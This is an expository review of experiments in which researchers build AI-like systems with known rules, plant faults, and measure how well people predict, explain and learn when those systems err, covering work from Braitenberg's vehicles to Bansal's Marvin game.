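# How people learn and explain AI behaviour in systems with known rules

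## What a known-rule study is

A known-rule study is an experiment on how people understand an AI system whose decision rules the experimenter knows exactly. The system may be a small program, a robot or a simulated AI. Participants watch it or use it, then predict or explain its behaviour, and the experimenter marks their answers against the rules. Much of this work belongs to explainable AI, research that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to their users. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) describe the field's measurement problem, which is how to tell whether a user has understood a system that comes with an explanation of how it works.

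*How to Answer Why* (Schrills and Franke, 2020) describes a simple design for answering that question. Participants read a series of patient profiles with symptoms. Beside each profile they see the verdict of a mock-up AI that classifies patients as diabetic or not, using rules the researchers wrote. After a set number of cases, participants try to reconstruct those rules by building if-then statements from a selection list, in a format taken from tutoring software. Each statement has a relevance clause, which sets out when the rule applies, and a satisfaction clause, which sets out what must then be true. The participant also chooses whether meeting both makes the verdict more or less likely. For example, a reconstructed rule might say that when blood glucose is above a certain level and the patient reports fatigue, a verdict of "diabetes" becomes more likely. The researchers then count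 the correct elements, the missing elements and the correct relations.

Schrills and Franke proposed this procedure in a short paper and did not test it. They wrote that the next step was to find out whether people can express what they believe about a system in such clauses. The proposal is still a good example because the parts of a known-rule study are easy to see in it.

The rules the researchers wrote are the ground truth, meaning the actual rule or cause of the behaviour, and the researchers mark answers against them. Because they write the rules, they can also deliberately add problems like those in real systems, such as bad decisions caused by too little training data. A planted fault is a defect or hidden behaviour of this kind that the experimenter knows in advance. For instance, a researcher could add a rule that ignores fatigue in patients over seventy and see who notices.

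Participants form a mental model from the cases, an internal picture of how the system works that they use to predict and explain it. The concept came into computing research from cognitive psychology. Wrong mental models can cause harm. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a project's .gitignore (a list of files to keep out of version control). Sensitive data may then go to an outside company without the programmer knowing.

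Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that a mental model must let the user work out how a system would respond to a different input. It does not have to copy the system's machinery. They give the example of a refrigerator, whose controls people can use without understanding the thermodynamic cycle inside. Researchers therefore distinguish a picture of how a system behaves from a picture of how it works internally. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 empirical studies and found this distinction too narrow for the field, since some studies looked for analogies or for human-like pictures of the AI. Two studies that both report on "mental models" may thus have measured rather different things.

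### Three ways to be wrong about a system

Schrills and Franke treat a mental model as a set of knowledge elements with relations between them. The model can differ from the ground truth in three ways.

A user's understanding of the classifier may be missing an element. For example, the user may not know that the classifier takes account of when someone requests the diagnosis, since meals affect blood sugar. The user may also include an irrelevant element, such as the patient's sex when no rule uses it. Or the user may get the relation between elements wrong. In Schrills and Franke's example, a user supposes that the classifier assesses blood glucose differently in diabetics and in healthy people, but its training data may have included too few diabetics for it to do so.

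The distinction matters because different errors can produce the same wrong prediction. Someone who has never heard of the time-of-day rule and someone who has the glucose relation backwards may misjudge the same patient, but they need different corrections. Schrills and Franke therefore reject the number of correct predictions as a sufficient measure. The question format also limits which errors researchers can detect. If they ask only for a list of factors, they can identify missing and irrelevant elements. If they ask which factors are related, they can also identify some wrong relations, but to identify all of them they have to ask which factor affects which.

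Correct predictions can also hide errors in understanding. Hoffman and colleagues cite 1984 work by Berry and Broadbent in which people could control a simulated industrial process well while understanding it poorly or even wrongly. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reported that, in its two best-informed groups, roughly half of the people who predicted accurately did not name the AI's rule when asked to describe it.

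### Why an ordinary trained model does not allow this marking

The researcher can still mark predictions if a neural network trained on hospital records replaces the mock-up. The researcher shows the participant a new patient, asks what the network will output, and then runs the network to check. This test, called forward simulation, works on any system the researcher can run.

Explanations are harder to mark. Suppose a participant writes that the network relies on blood glucose and fatigue. Marking that answer requires knowing what the network does rely on, and nobody can state its full rule. Training produced a large collection of numerical weights and no written rule. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, reports that mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover algorithms from such weights, had made progress only on toy models and small fragments of larger networks.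 It also warns that the field's methods can mistake coincidental patterns in the data for mechanisms.

Watching the network for longer would not solve the problem. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) call behaviour weak evidence about how a network computes. They also argue that there is still no proper account of when an experiment settles the question, including how many interventions on the network it would take and what guarantee they would give. Researchers therefore have nothing certain to check the participant's account against. They could compare it with an expert's opinion or an explanation tool's output, but either may be mistaken, and if one disagrees with the participant, researchers cannot tell which is wrong.

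Researchers can answer some questions without knowing a system's rules. As Schrills and Franke point out, a researcher can record a person's mental model of any system before and after an explanation and see which elements changed. But the researcher needs to know the rules to tell whether the explanation improved the mental model.

Asking people how well they understand a system is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) placed a patrol robot in the geriatric unit of a care centre for five weeks, where it alerted nursing staff to hazards such as a patient on the floor. The researchers knew how the robot worked, so they could mark the staff's answers to multiple-choice questions about it. They also asked the staff to rate their own understanding. An introductory tutorial covered only some of the robot's features. For the features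 it left out, the average self-rating of the 19 people who answered both before and after rose from 0.16 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their score for correct answers rose from 0.24 to 0.30, a change small enough to be chance.

The drawback of known rules is that they are artificial. A rule short enough to write down may be unlike anything a large network has learned, so findings about the rule may not apply to the network.

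### Who knows the rules, and who does the explaining

The word "transparent" causes some confusion because it can mean that the experimenter knows the rules or that the participant can see them. Schrills and Franke's classifier is transparent only in the first sense. Its rules must be hidden from participants, who could otherwise copy them out.

Popowski and colleagues used the same arrangement on a much larger scale. They showed each of 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms and told them nothing about the algorithm. The participants then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Some of the algorithms relied on a large language model, so the researchers knew only part of the rule. They knew what they had asked the model to judge but not how it computed the answer.

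"Explanation" also has two meanings. A participant's explanation is their account of why the system behaves as it does. A supplied explanation is one that the experimenter or an explanation tool gives the participant. In the diabetes study, the reconstructed rules are the participant's explanation, and a note beside each verdict reading "high glucose, fatigue" would be a supplied one. Researchers score the participant's explanation to find out what the person believes. The supplied explanation is part of what they are testing, and it can be wrong. Explanation correctness is how closely a supplied explanation matches what actually drove the decision. An experimenter who knows the rule can deliberately lower correctness, as in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, where it ranged from 100% down to 55%.

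The two are harder to separate in an experiment than in theory. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, warn that experimental procedures tacitly oblige users to explain the system to themselves. Hoffman and colleagues collect evidence that explaining something to oneself tends to improve understanding. So a participant who is given no explanation but has to justify every prediction may learn from doing so. If only the group given explanations had to justify its predictions, the researcher could mistake a gain from justifying them for an effect of the explanations.

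### Braitenberg's vehicles

Working out a system's rules from its behaviour is difficult even when the rules are very simple. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made this point in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments about small machines whose sensors drive their motors directly. Course notes from the University of Sussex describe two of them. Vehicle 2a speeds up near a source of stimulation and tends to turn away from it. Vehicle 2b has the same parts, but the connections between its sensors and motors are crossed. It veers towards the source and hits it at speed. Braitenberg wrote that an onlooker would call 2a a coward and 2b aggressive.

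Braitenberg concluded that it is easy to build a machine that does certain tricks and much harder to guess a machine's structure from the outside. Chialvo (2008), in *Emergent complexity*, calls this the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention" and quotes the reason for it. The builder deduces behaviour directly from the mechanism, whereas the observer has to search for the mechanism by induction. Braitenberg also claims in this passage that nobody can determine the exact mechanism without opening the box, because many different mechanisms produce identical behaviour, and that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity. Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007), a class exercise, presents both of these claims to students.

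Different rules can logically produce identical behaviour, which makes participants' answers hard to mark. A participant may propose rules for the diabetes classifier that differ from the written ones but give the same verdict on every profile in the study. Marking that answer wrong would be unfair, since no profile in the study could have shown the participant the difference. The experimenter can include profiles on which the rival rules disagree, or accept any rules that fit. A selection list like Schrills and Franke's also helps by reducing the number of rival rules.

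A thought experiment cannot show whether people really overestimate complexity. The Swarthmore exercise had students test this with three simulated robots that ran the same light-seeking program, two of which carried light bulbs on their backs. Each student asked three people to watch for at least five minutes and describe what the robots were doing. The student then considered whether the descriptions involved wants and likes, or more elaborate controls than the robots had. The exercise was coursework and does not count as evidence, but it is a small example of a known-rule study.

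Seeing a system's rules may help people explain its behaviour less than one would expect. Brown University's *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, another set of course notes, says that even with the program or the wiring diagram, it is quite hard to explain exactly how the mechanism produces the behaviour. Someone who has read the diabetes classifier's full rule list might still be unable to say why a particular patient received the label. Experimenters therefore have reason to test both people who have read the rules and people who have only watched the results.

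The experimenter first builds the system, writes down its rules and plants any faults. Participants watch the system, try their own inputs or read its rules, with or without a supplied explanation. They then predict what the system will do, try to make it produce a given result, or explain why it behaves as it does. Finally, the experimenter marks their answers against the ground truth and examines the mistakes.

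## Building a system whose rules are known

An imaginary parcel sorter can illustrate the choices an experimenter makes. Every parcel is large or small, red or blue, and starred or plain, which gives eight types. The intended rule sends large parcels to lane A and small ones to lane B, regardless of colour or star. The sorter may follow a different rule from the one its builder intended, and how easily that happens depends on the kind of system.

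### Kinds of system

The simplest option is a list of condition-action rules, such as "if a parcel is large, send it to lane A" and "if a parcel is small, send it to lane B". The experimenter knows the output for every parcel and which rule produced it. With a longer list, the experimenter has to decide what happens when two rules apply at once, or none does.

A logical formula over the features can describe the same sorter. It gives the lane for all eight types but doesn't specify how the machine works out the answer. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) specify this too in *XAI-Units*, by building neural networks by hand to carry out any formula made of "and", "or" and "not". They use the networks to test tools that score how much each input feature contributed to an output, but they list the correct scores as unavailable for formulas in general. An experimenter who knows a formula exactly can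 therefore check a participant's statement of the rule, but may have no correct score for checking a claim such as "size counted for 70%".

A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states. Its current state and the input determine either its next state or the probability of each possible next state. For example, a parcel sorter could switch to a "lane A full" state after ten large parcels and send everything to lane B until someone empties lane A. Researchers can build a simple chatbot this way. They then know all its states and the rules for moving between them, including any probabilities. The program should keep a log because researchers can't know the outcome of a chance move in advance.

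Robots often run on a prioritised plan, as the R5 robot does. A parcel robot might stop for people first, recharge when its battery is low, and sort parcels only when neither applies. The experimenter knows the priorities but not what the sensors will detect. If a shadow sets off the person detector, the robot follows its plan and stops, even though nobody is there.

A simulated classifier can show preset answers instead of computing them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, the researchers set the AI's answer for each time series when they generated the series, so they knew every answer and which part of the series it was based on. The drawback is that participants can see only the cases the researchers prepared. To let participants try their own cases, the system needs a working rule.

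The last option is to generate artificial data from a known rule and train a model on it. The experimenter knows how the data arose and can run the model on any input, but cannot assume that the model learned the rule. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) therefore distinguishes the features responsible for the labels in the data from the features that influence the model's output.

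### Counting a rule's complexity

Experimenters need to compare the difficulty of rules before anyone tries to learn them. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, measured a rule by the length of the shortest formula equivalent to it. He counted literals, meaning each mention of a feature or its opposite. Listing every parcel that goes to lane A takes twelve:

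(large and red and starred) or (large and red and plain) or (large and blue and starred) or (large and blue and plain)

The star makes no difference, so this shortens to "(large and red) or (large and blue)". Colour makes no difference either, so the rule shortens to "large", which has a complexity of 1.

Now suppose lane A takes parcels that are either large and red or small and blue. Each lane gets half of the large parcels and half of the red ones, so neither size nor colour alone predicts the lane. The shortest formula for this rule is "(large and red) or (small and blue)", so its complexity is 4.

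There are six logically distinct ways to divide eight such objects into two groups of four. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins found in 1961 that people learn the one-feature rule most easily, then the two-feature rule just described, then three intermediate rules, and finally the hardest rule. Feldman's counts for the six were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches that order. He then tested 41 kinds of rule on 215 people. They studied drawings of "amoebas" sorted into examples and non-examples, then classified each drawing from memory. Complexity and whether the examples were the smaller or the larger group together explained about half of the variation in performance.

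The match with the 1961 order is less exact than it looks, because Feldman shortened his formulas by approximate methods. Under one of the rules he scored as 6, small parcels go to lane A unless they are both red and starred, and large blue starred parcels go there too. The same rule can be written as "(small and plain) or (blue and starred)", which has four literals. That gives it the same score as the two-feature rule, although people in the classic experiments found it harder. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) reports that in later experiments people found the two-feature rule easier only under certain instructions, such as those that encouraged them to look for rules.

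The count also depends on which logical operators the formula may use. With "if and only if", the two-feature rule becomes "large if and only if red", and its complexity falls from 4 to 2. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) describes the same effect across all 65,536 possible rules over four two-valued features. A language with nine operators can express every rule in at most eight symbols, but with only "or" and "not", some rules need up to thirty-five. Researchers also can't easily discover which operators people think in. In simulations of experiments designed to infer the operators from learning data, fewer than one in a hundred experiments succeeded.

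Some researchers count operators instead of literals, which suits numerical features such as weight. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024), a study of language models, gives "between 5 and 10" a complexity of 3, counting two comparisons and one "and". A complexity score therefore means little unless the study reports what it counted and which operators it allowed.

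None of these counts reflects what the features look like. Pape and colleagues point out that the usual order of difficulty holds for adults when the features are easy to tell apart, such as size, shape and shading. When the features are brightness, saturation and hue, the two-feature rule goes from second easiest to second hardest. The parcel sorter's features are easy to tell apart, so the usual order should hold.

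### Swapping the features

If every participant gets the size rule and learns it quickly, the experimenter cannot tell whether one-feature rules are easy to learn or size is easy to notice. The experimenter can solve this by keeping the rule's logical form and swapping the features between participants. The parcel rule has six equivalent versions, since size, colour or the star can decide the lane and either value of that feature can lead to lane A. Feldman had a computer shuffle the features at random for each new rule, so that each feature played every logical role about equally often.

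Swapping spreads the effect of an eye-catching feature across the study but does not remove it. A participant whose rule depends on colour may still find the task easier than one whose rule depends on a small star. The experimenter should therefore record who received which version.

### Irrelevant features, chance and hidden states

Irrelevant features make a rule harder to find without making it longer. With three two-valued features, there are eight parcel types and 2⁸, or 256, ways to assign them to two lanes. Adding a ribbon to some parcels gives sixteen types and 65,536 possible assignments. After someone has seen half the types, 16 rules still fit what they saw in the original sorter, compared with 256 in the sorter with ribbons. People never consider most of these rules, but the experimenter must show enough types to rule out the ones they are likely to think of.

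Chance in the rule limits how accurately anyone can predict the outcome. Suppose each parcel has a 90% chance of going to its usual lane. A participant who always predicts the usual lane will be right 90% of the time. Another who knows the same odds, and tries to match them by predicting the other lane one time in ten, will be right only 82% of the time. Both understand the rule equally well, so the experimenter should not interpret the difference in scores as a difference in knowledge.

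A hidden state can look like chance. In the sorter that fills up, two identical parcels can go to different lanes depending on how many parcels came before them. A participant who cannot see the lane might reasonably call the sorter random. Participants need to see a long enough run of parcels to notice that lane A always takes ten large ones first.

### Invented domains

People could guess the parcel sorter's rule before seeing any parcels, because they may already expect a depot to separate parcels by size. Several research groups have avoided this problem in their experiments by inventing a domain that nobody knows anything about.

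*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes six experiments in which a supposed AI recommended meals (in three experiments) or medicines (in the other three) for aliens. Participants could see the AI's rules and used them to answer questions about its recommendations. Each question concerned a different alien, to discourage people from carrying over what they had learned. An on-screen dictionary told them, for example, which foods were grains. The researchers recruited 150 people for each experiment and excluded 533 of the 900, mostly for failing the practice questions, which left 367.

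Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Giving a concept its own name and definition made the other lines shorter, but people took 8 seconds longer to answer in the food experiments and 13 seconds longer in the medical ones than when the rules spelled out the concept each time. Accuracy did not change reliably with complexity, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

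Participants in the alien meal and medicine tasks read the rules, but *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) had its participants discover them by feeding a pack of aliens called shubs. They made twelve choices, each of up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank depending on what they chose. The order of the plant colours varied at random between participants. After every second choice, everyone saw a summary of what they had done. One group also saw counterfactual explanations, which showed a different choice that would have led to a better result.

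The researchers ran two versions, each with 45 people. In the three-plant version, the pack did better with more of plant 2, up to five leaves, but only if the meal also had one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. This proved too hard to learn without explanations. By the last round, none of the 19 people analysed in the group without them had raised their pack above the minimum of two shubs, while the group with explanations was improving. The two-plant version dropped the condition on plant 5. Some people without explanations improved in this version, but the group with explanations was clearly ahead from the fifth round onwards.

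The condition on plant 5 probably made such a difference because it left participants in the three-plant version few chances to see plant 2 affect the result. A random choice of leaves meets the conditions on plants 4 and 5 about 12% of the time, or once or twice in twelve rounds. If only plant 4 has a condition, a random choice meets it about 29% of the time, or three or four times in twelve rounds. An experimenter can calculate these rates before recruiting anyone.

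The model behind the game was a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of if-then splits. Kuhl and colleagues trained it on artificial data that followed the rule, and it accounted for about 89% of the variation in test data, so it only approximated the rule. They limited the tree's depth because a deeper tree might have picked up accidental patterns and recommended changes to irrelevant plants. Lage and colleagues avoided this risk by writing their rules by hand. Kuhl and colleagues wanted explanations from a real model because they thought a test should allow for the unhelpful explanations that real methods sometimes produce.

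### Checking what a trained model learned

High accuracy alone does not show that a model learned the intended rule. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes networks that recognise geometric shapes against busy picture-book backgrounds, and concludes from their accuracy of around 99% that they were responding to the shapes. If the backgrounds were random, that accuracy is a good reason to rule them out, but it does not show whether a network recognises a triangle by its outline or by a single corner.

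Test accuracy can't show which of two features a model learned if the features always occur together. Suppose that every large parcel in the training data is red and every small one is blue. A model that learned "red" instead of "large" would score 100% on test parcels from the same source. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, says that synthetic data can supply a ground truth when they encode exactly one rationale. These parcels encode two, size and colour, and the experimenter can find out which one the model learned by showing it a large blue parcel.

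Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turn this kind of check into a formula. The importance of a part of the input is the model's output on the full input minus its output after the experimenter alters or removes that part:

importance = f(input) − f(input with the part altered)

If the sorter's score for lane A drops from 0.98 to 0.03 when a large parcel is made small, the importance of size for that parcel is 0.95. Such changes are easy to make in synthetic data. Removing an object from a photograph means filling the gap, and the model may react to whatever fills it.

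Changing one feature at a time can still miss features that matter. If the sorter had learned "large or red", a large red parcel would stay in lane A if only its size changed to small or only its colour changed to blue, so both features would seem unimportant. With eight types of parcel, the experimenter can test them all, but testing every possible image is impossible.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, ran this kind of check before testing people. Their dataset, Two4Two, contains pictures of two abstract animals made of blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has that pair moved outwards. Within a narrow range of leg positions, the picture could show either animal. In that range, the researchers made Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue, so a network could classify the animals better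 by learning colour. Where the legs made the animal clear, they gave Peekies mostly cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly rounded ones. Background and posture were unrelated to which animal was shown.

The trained network was 96.7% accurate. The researchers then changed one attribute at a time and recorded how often the network's classification flipped. They also used R² to measure how consistently a change pushed the network's score in one direction, from 0 for no consistent effect to 1 for a perfectly consistent one.

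In the main user study, the researchers kept data from 192 of the 240 people who completed the task. Participants rated each attribute as relevant or irrelevant to the network after seeing one of three displays. A grid showed images sorted by how certain the network was. A counterfactual display showed images gradually altered to change the network's verdict. A concept display highlighted image regions linked to patterns found automatically inside the network.

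| Attribute | Verdict flipped | R² | Correct ratings: grid | Correct ratings: counterfactuals | Correct ratings: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.93 | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.75 | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | about 3.5% | 0.00 | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |

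Changing the posture, which was supposed to be irrelevant, flipped the verdict almost as often as changing the block shape, so counting flips would not have been enough to decide which attributes were relevant. Only R² clearly separates the two, because changing the posture shifted the score in no consistent direction. Even after the check, the ground truth for "relevant" depended partly on the choice of measure.

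Overall, people were right 80.8% of the time with the grid and 84.5% with counterfactuals, a difference that could be due to chance. With concepts they were right 32.2% of the time, worse than guessing. The background changed very slightly in the counterfactual images. Of the 21 people who mentioned this, 12 rated the background as relevant.

People using the grid found block shape far more often than colour, although the network depended more on colour. The researchers had expected colour to be harder to notice because it was related to the animal only when the legs were ambiguous. Participants in an earlier study of 50 people also found colour less often, with 49% of those kept in the analysis identifying it and 86% identifying leg position. Some participants in the main study reasoned that colour could not matter because they had seen both blue Peekies and blue Stretchies. Most participants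 who, like these, expected every image to fit the rule missed the colour cue.

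## Planting faults that people can find

Participants can recognise a planted fault only if they know what the system should have done. Suppose the experimenter reprograms the parcel sorter to send small red parcels to lane A. Large parcels still go to lane A and small blue ones to lane B. Participants who know that lane A is for large parcels will notice that the small red ones are in the wrong lane. Others will see a working sorter with a slightly odd rule, "large or red goes to lane A", which has only two literals.

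The experimenter can avoid this by explaining the intended rule or by telling participants after each parcel whether the lane was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people had repeated conversations with an AI adviser. They adjusted to the quality of its advice only when they got explicit feedback on their answers. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong on every earlier trial was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

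### Kinds of fault

The table shows five ways in which the parcel sorter could depart from its intended rule of sorting by size.

| Kind of fault | What the sorter does | Parcels it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | Sends small red parcels to lane A | Small red (two of the eight types) |
| Ignored input | Takes no account of size and sends everything to lane B | All large parcels (four types) |
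| Spurious cue | Sends red parcels to lane A and blue ones to lane B | Large blue and small red (four types) |
| Random failure | Sends one parcel in ten to the wrong lane | Any type |
| Change partway | Works for twenty parcels, then sends small red ones to lane A | None at first, then small red |

The kinds of fault overlap. A sorter that goes by colour also ignores size, so a participant who reports either fault is right. This sorter makes no mistakes in a session where size and colour always go together.

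Each kind of fault can vary in frequency, in regularity (how well the visible features predict the error) and in how much the participant loses from a mistake. Changing one often changes another. For example, limiting the fault to small red parcels with a star makes its description longer but also halves its frequency. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments that each used a different task and planted only one kind of fault.

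### Marvin and the error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied faults that depend on visible features. In their game, participants decide whether objects on an assembly line are defective. An AI adviser called Marvin recommends an answer, and the participant can accept it or press a "compute" button to get the right answer, then sees the result. Accepting good advice earns 4 cents, accepting bad advice loses 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. A random rule determines which objects are defective, but the researchers did not intend participants to learn it; to score well, participants have to learn when Marvin is wrong.

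The rule separating the cases an AI gets right from those it gets wrong is its error boundary. If x is an object and h(x) is Marvin's recommendation, the error boundary is a function

f: (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

that gives T when the recommendation is correct and F when it is not. The participant's mental model is a similar function, m: x′ → {T, F}, where x′ stands for the features the participant can see. An error boundary differs from a decision boundary, which separates the objects Marvin labels defective from those it labels sound. In the faulty parcel sorter, the decision boundary separates lane A parcels from lane B parcels, and the error boundary separates small red parcels from all the others.

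When the two functions disagree, the participant either accepts bad advice, which costs 16 cents, or overrides good advice, which gives up 4 cents. If Marvin is right about an object with probability p, accepting earns an average of 4p − 16(1 − p) cents, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. These payoffs can make people behave differently even if they understand the errors no better. A participant who has noticed no pattern in the errors should check every parcel if the sorter is right 75% of the time, and accept every answer if it is right 87.5% of the time.

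For each condition, the researchers hired 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. As Feldman did, they varied the features at random, so one worker's Marvin might fail on red squares and another's on blue circles.

Bansal and colleagues follow one worker. Objects had three visible features, and Marvin, the AI adviser, was wrong about every small circle, whatever its colour. The worker accepted Marvin's advice on a small red circle, lost 16 cents, and soon began to override it on small red circles. She kept accepting its advice on small blue circles and losing money. Eventually she overrode that advice too, but then accepted Marvin's advice on a small red circle again and lost money. After that, she overrode Marvin on all small circles and made the best choice every time. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

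The researchers call a belief like "small red circles" over-fitted, because it misses cases inside the boundary. An over-generalised belief, such as "all small shapes", includes cases outside it. They inferred the worker's beliefs from her clicks, but the clicks don't explain her last mistake. If she had learned about red and blue circles separately, she should have overridden Marvin on both. She may have forgotten about the red ones, or decided she had been wrong about them. The researchers would have had to ask her which.

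Across the experiments, workers' choices came closer to the best possible ones as the rounds went by. The form of the boundary affected how well they did:

- **Simple or complex.** Workers scored higher when one pair of features defined the errors, such as "red and square", than when two pairs did, such as "red and square, or small and circle".
- **Number of features.** Scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features.
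- **Length of a single condition.** For a given number of features, scores rose when more features had to be present together for Marvin to fail.

The last result seems to contradict the first, since a longer condition is more complex, but Bansal and colleagues explain that a longer condition also makes the errors more specific. If each feature has two equally common values, "small" covers half of all objects, "small and circle" a quarter, and "small and circle and red" an eighth. A participant given the longest condition has more to learn but fewer kinds of object to watch for. The length of a fault's description is a poor guide to how much the fault will lower a participant's score.

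The researchers also made the boundary uncertain. In the basic game, Marvin always failed on objects that met the condition and never on others. In a second version it failed on 85% of the objects that met the condition, and in a third on 70%, but never on the rest. The share of workers making the best choice rose over time in all three versions and reached 100%. In a fourth version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that met the condition and 15% of those that did not, and the share making the best choice stayed close to 50%.

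The payoffs may explain part of this. In the fourth version, accepting Marvin's advice on an object outside the condition paid an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the other versions. Even a worker who understood the boundary perfectly had little to gain from accepting, and one wrong recommendation would cancel the average gain from sixteen rounds.

Bansal and colleagues removed the workers who scored in the bottom quarter, to exclude people who were not trying. Such workers are a real problem on paid platforms, but a low score can also mean that someone tried and did not learn. The 100% figure describes only the workers who remained, so it cannot show what share of people would learn the boundary. The removal could also distort comparisons between conditions. The bottom quarter may be mostly careless workers in an easy condition but include many people who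 were trying in a hard one. Removing them would make the hard condition look easier than it was.

A check that does not depend on learning avoids this problem. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) used an attention check, which 93.5% of participants passed.

### Faults that go against expectations

Some faults are harder to learn because they contradict what people already believe about AI. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI was right about which colour had the most dots in a brief animation. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants found out after each of 50 trials whether they had judged it correctly.

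The researchers planted a different relation between the AI's confidence and its correctness in each of four groups. With ordinary confidence scores, participants' accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten. It rose from 55% to 87% when the AI was overconfident, and from 62% to 88% when it was underconfident. In the fourth group, where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%.

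The reversed scores carried as much information as the ordinary ones, and the rule "high means wrong" is as short as "high means right". Yet 44% of people in the reversed group did not exceed 60% accuracy in the last twenty trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. A model that Li and Steyvers fitted to the answers suggests that these people had largely stopped using the confidence scores and had not learned to reverse them. If the researchers had removed the lowest-scoring quarter of this group, they would have excluded more than half of the people who failed to learn.

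Anthis and colleagues also planted a surprising fault, but it made less difference than they expected. They showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and planted one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw it fail on complex ones bid 25, a difference that could be due to chance. The bids measure how much people were willing to rely on the tool, not whether they had noticed which diagrams it failed on.

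### Failures with no pattern

If a system fails at random, there is no error boundary to find, and participants can learn only how often it fails. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) studied how people learn this in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* They reanalysed three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, using data from 240 students who classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, the students learned whether the adviser had been right and estimated the probability that it would be right about the next one. In most versions of the task, the adviser's reliability changed without warning. In one version, it fell from 90% to 30% for 40 ships and then returned to 90%.

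The students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and did not fully reach it. The adviser's latest answer had a large effect. A simple formula called the delta rule describes this kind of learning:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. With α at 0.1, one error lowers an estimate of 75% to 67.5%.

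The model that fitted best in seven of the eight conditions keeps two such estimates, one slow and one fast. It outputs the slow one unless the two differ by more than a threshold. A gap that large suggests the adviser has changed, so the model switches to the fast one. In one condition, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.38 and the average threshold was 0.35. Someone with those values whose estimates both start at 75% would report 73% after one error. After a second error in a row, the estimates would be 71% and 29%, which is far enough apart that the person would report 29%. After one correct answer, the person would return to the slow estimate and report 71%.

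When failures are planted at random, two participants who see equally many errors may give very different estimates, depending on whether the last two errors came together. The experimenter should therefore ask for estimates repeatedly or show everyone the same last few cases.

Not all the students learned in this way. For 83% of them, one model clearly fitted better than the others. Among these students, a model with no learning fitted best for between 7% and 47%, depending on the condition. This share was highest when reliability fell only from 90% to 70% for 40 ships. That drop added about eight errors to the four that students would otherwise have seen, and many students may not have noticed the change or may not have been trying to.

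### Changes partway through

A sudden fault can do more damage when people have already learned to rely on the system. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people made 30 chess decisions with AI advice. For one group, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after trial 20. Their final choices were good 69.6% of the time in trials 11 to 20. In trials 21 to 25, that rate fell to 20.8%, about what they would have scored by following all the advice. It rose to 32.8% in the last five trials. The choices they made before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so harder positions alone do not explain the decline.

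Ten trials after the change are too few to show how far people would eventually recover. Of the 48 people whose earlier scores were high enough for Liu to compare, only four got back to 90% of their earlier level.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found that even an update that made an AI more accurate could lower the joint performance of the person and the AI if it introduced errors where people had learned to trust the AI. They measured an update's compatibility with the old version as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one still gets right.

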